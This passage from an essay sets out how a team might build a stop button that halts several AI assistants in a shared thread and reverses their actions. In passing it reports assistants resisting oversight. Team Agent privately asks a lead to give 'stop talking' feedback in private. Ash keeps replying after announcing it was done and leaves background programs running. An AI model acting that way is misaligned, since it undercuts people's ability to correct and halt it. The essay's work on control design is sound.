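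For the approvals that remain, one assistant could give the best reason against the action. Like the dissenting adviser in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, this assistant would probably help people resist bad recommendations but also make them less likely to accept good ones. That makes sense when a wrong approval does more harm than a delay, but less so when customers can't upload anything and the rollback is easy to reverse.

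### A stop that reaches everything

Telling an assistant to stop may only affect what it says. When an engineering lead told Team Agent to "stop talking" in a team channel, it messaged the lead privately to ask that such feedback be given in private in future. Ash, in *Agents of Chaos*, kept replying after announcing that it was done. Muting an assistant, as the Open Floor Protocol allows, would reduce the number of messages but wouldn't stop a rollback.

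A stop button for Ana's thread would have to do several things at once:

1. The chat service stops sending messages to the assistants, so nothing in the thread triggers them.
2. Each maker's software cancels its assistant's current run, scheduled tasks and background jobs.
3. The release system and other tools reject new commands from the assistants' accounts.
4. Each maker's software reports what it cancelled, what had already finished and what is still running.

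The second step is the hardest, because one button has to reach three companies' systems. Each system also needs a record of which jobs its assistant has started. Without that record, stopping the model could leave jobs like Ash's endless background programs running.

Blocking commands at the release system works even if a maker's software doesn't respond, but it can't recall a command the system has already accepted. If a rollback updates ten servers a minute and Ana presses the button after three minutes, thirty servers already have the old version. Halting the rollback then could leave customers with different versions depending on which server they reach. For each kind of action, the team has to decide beforehand whether a stop means halting at once, finishing the current step or undoing what the assistant has done.

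People may not be able to undo what an assistant has done. Qadri and colleagues found that when Team Agent made a series of mistaken edits across a shared document, people had no easy way to isolate, check or reverse them. They recommend giving assistants separate permissions, marking their actions visibly and providing a clean way to undo them. With several assistants, the record also has to show which one made each change. Otherwise, Ana may undo the support assistant's correct edit along with the deployment assistant's mistake.

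The team also has to decide who may stop the assistants. Letting anyone in the thread do it seems reasonable, since Chloe may be the first to notice that customers' files are changing. Restarting them needs more care, because queued messages could trigger all three at once and an old approval could still be valid. Ana could restart the monitoring assistant first, since it is harmless while it only reads the logs, and have the deployment assistant ask for approval again before it changes anything.
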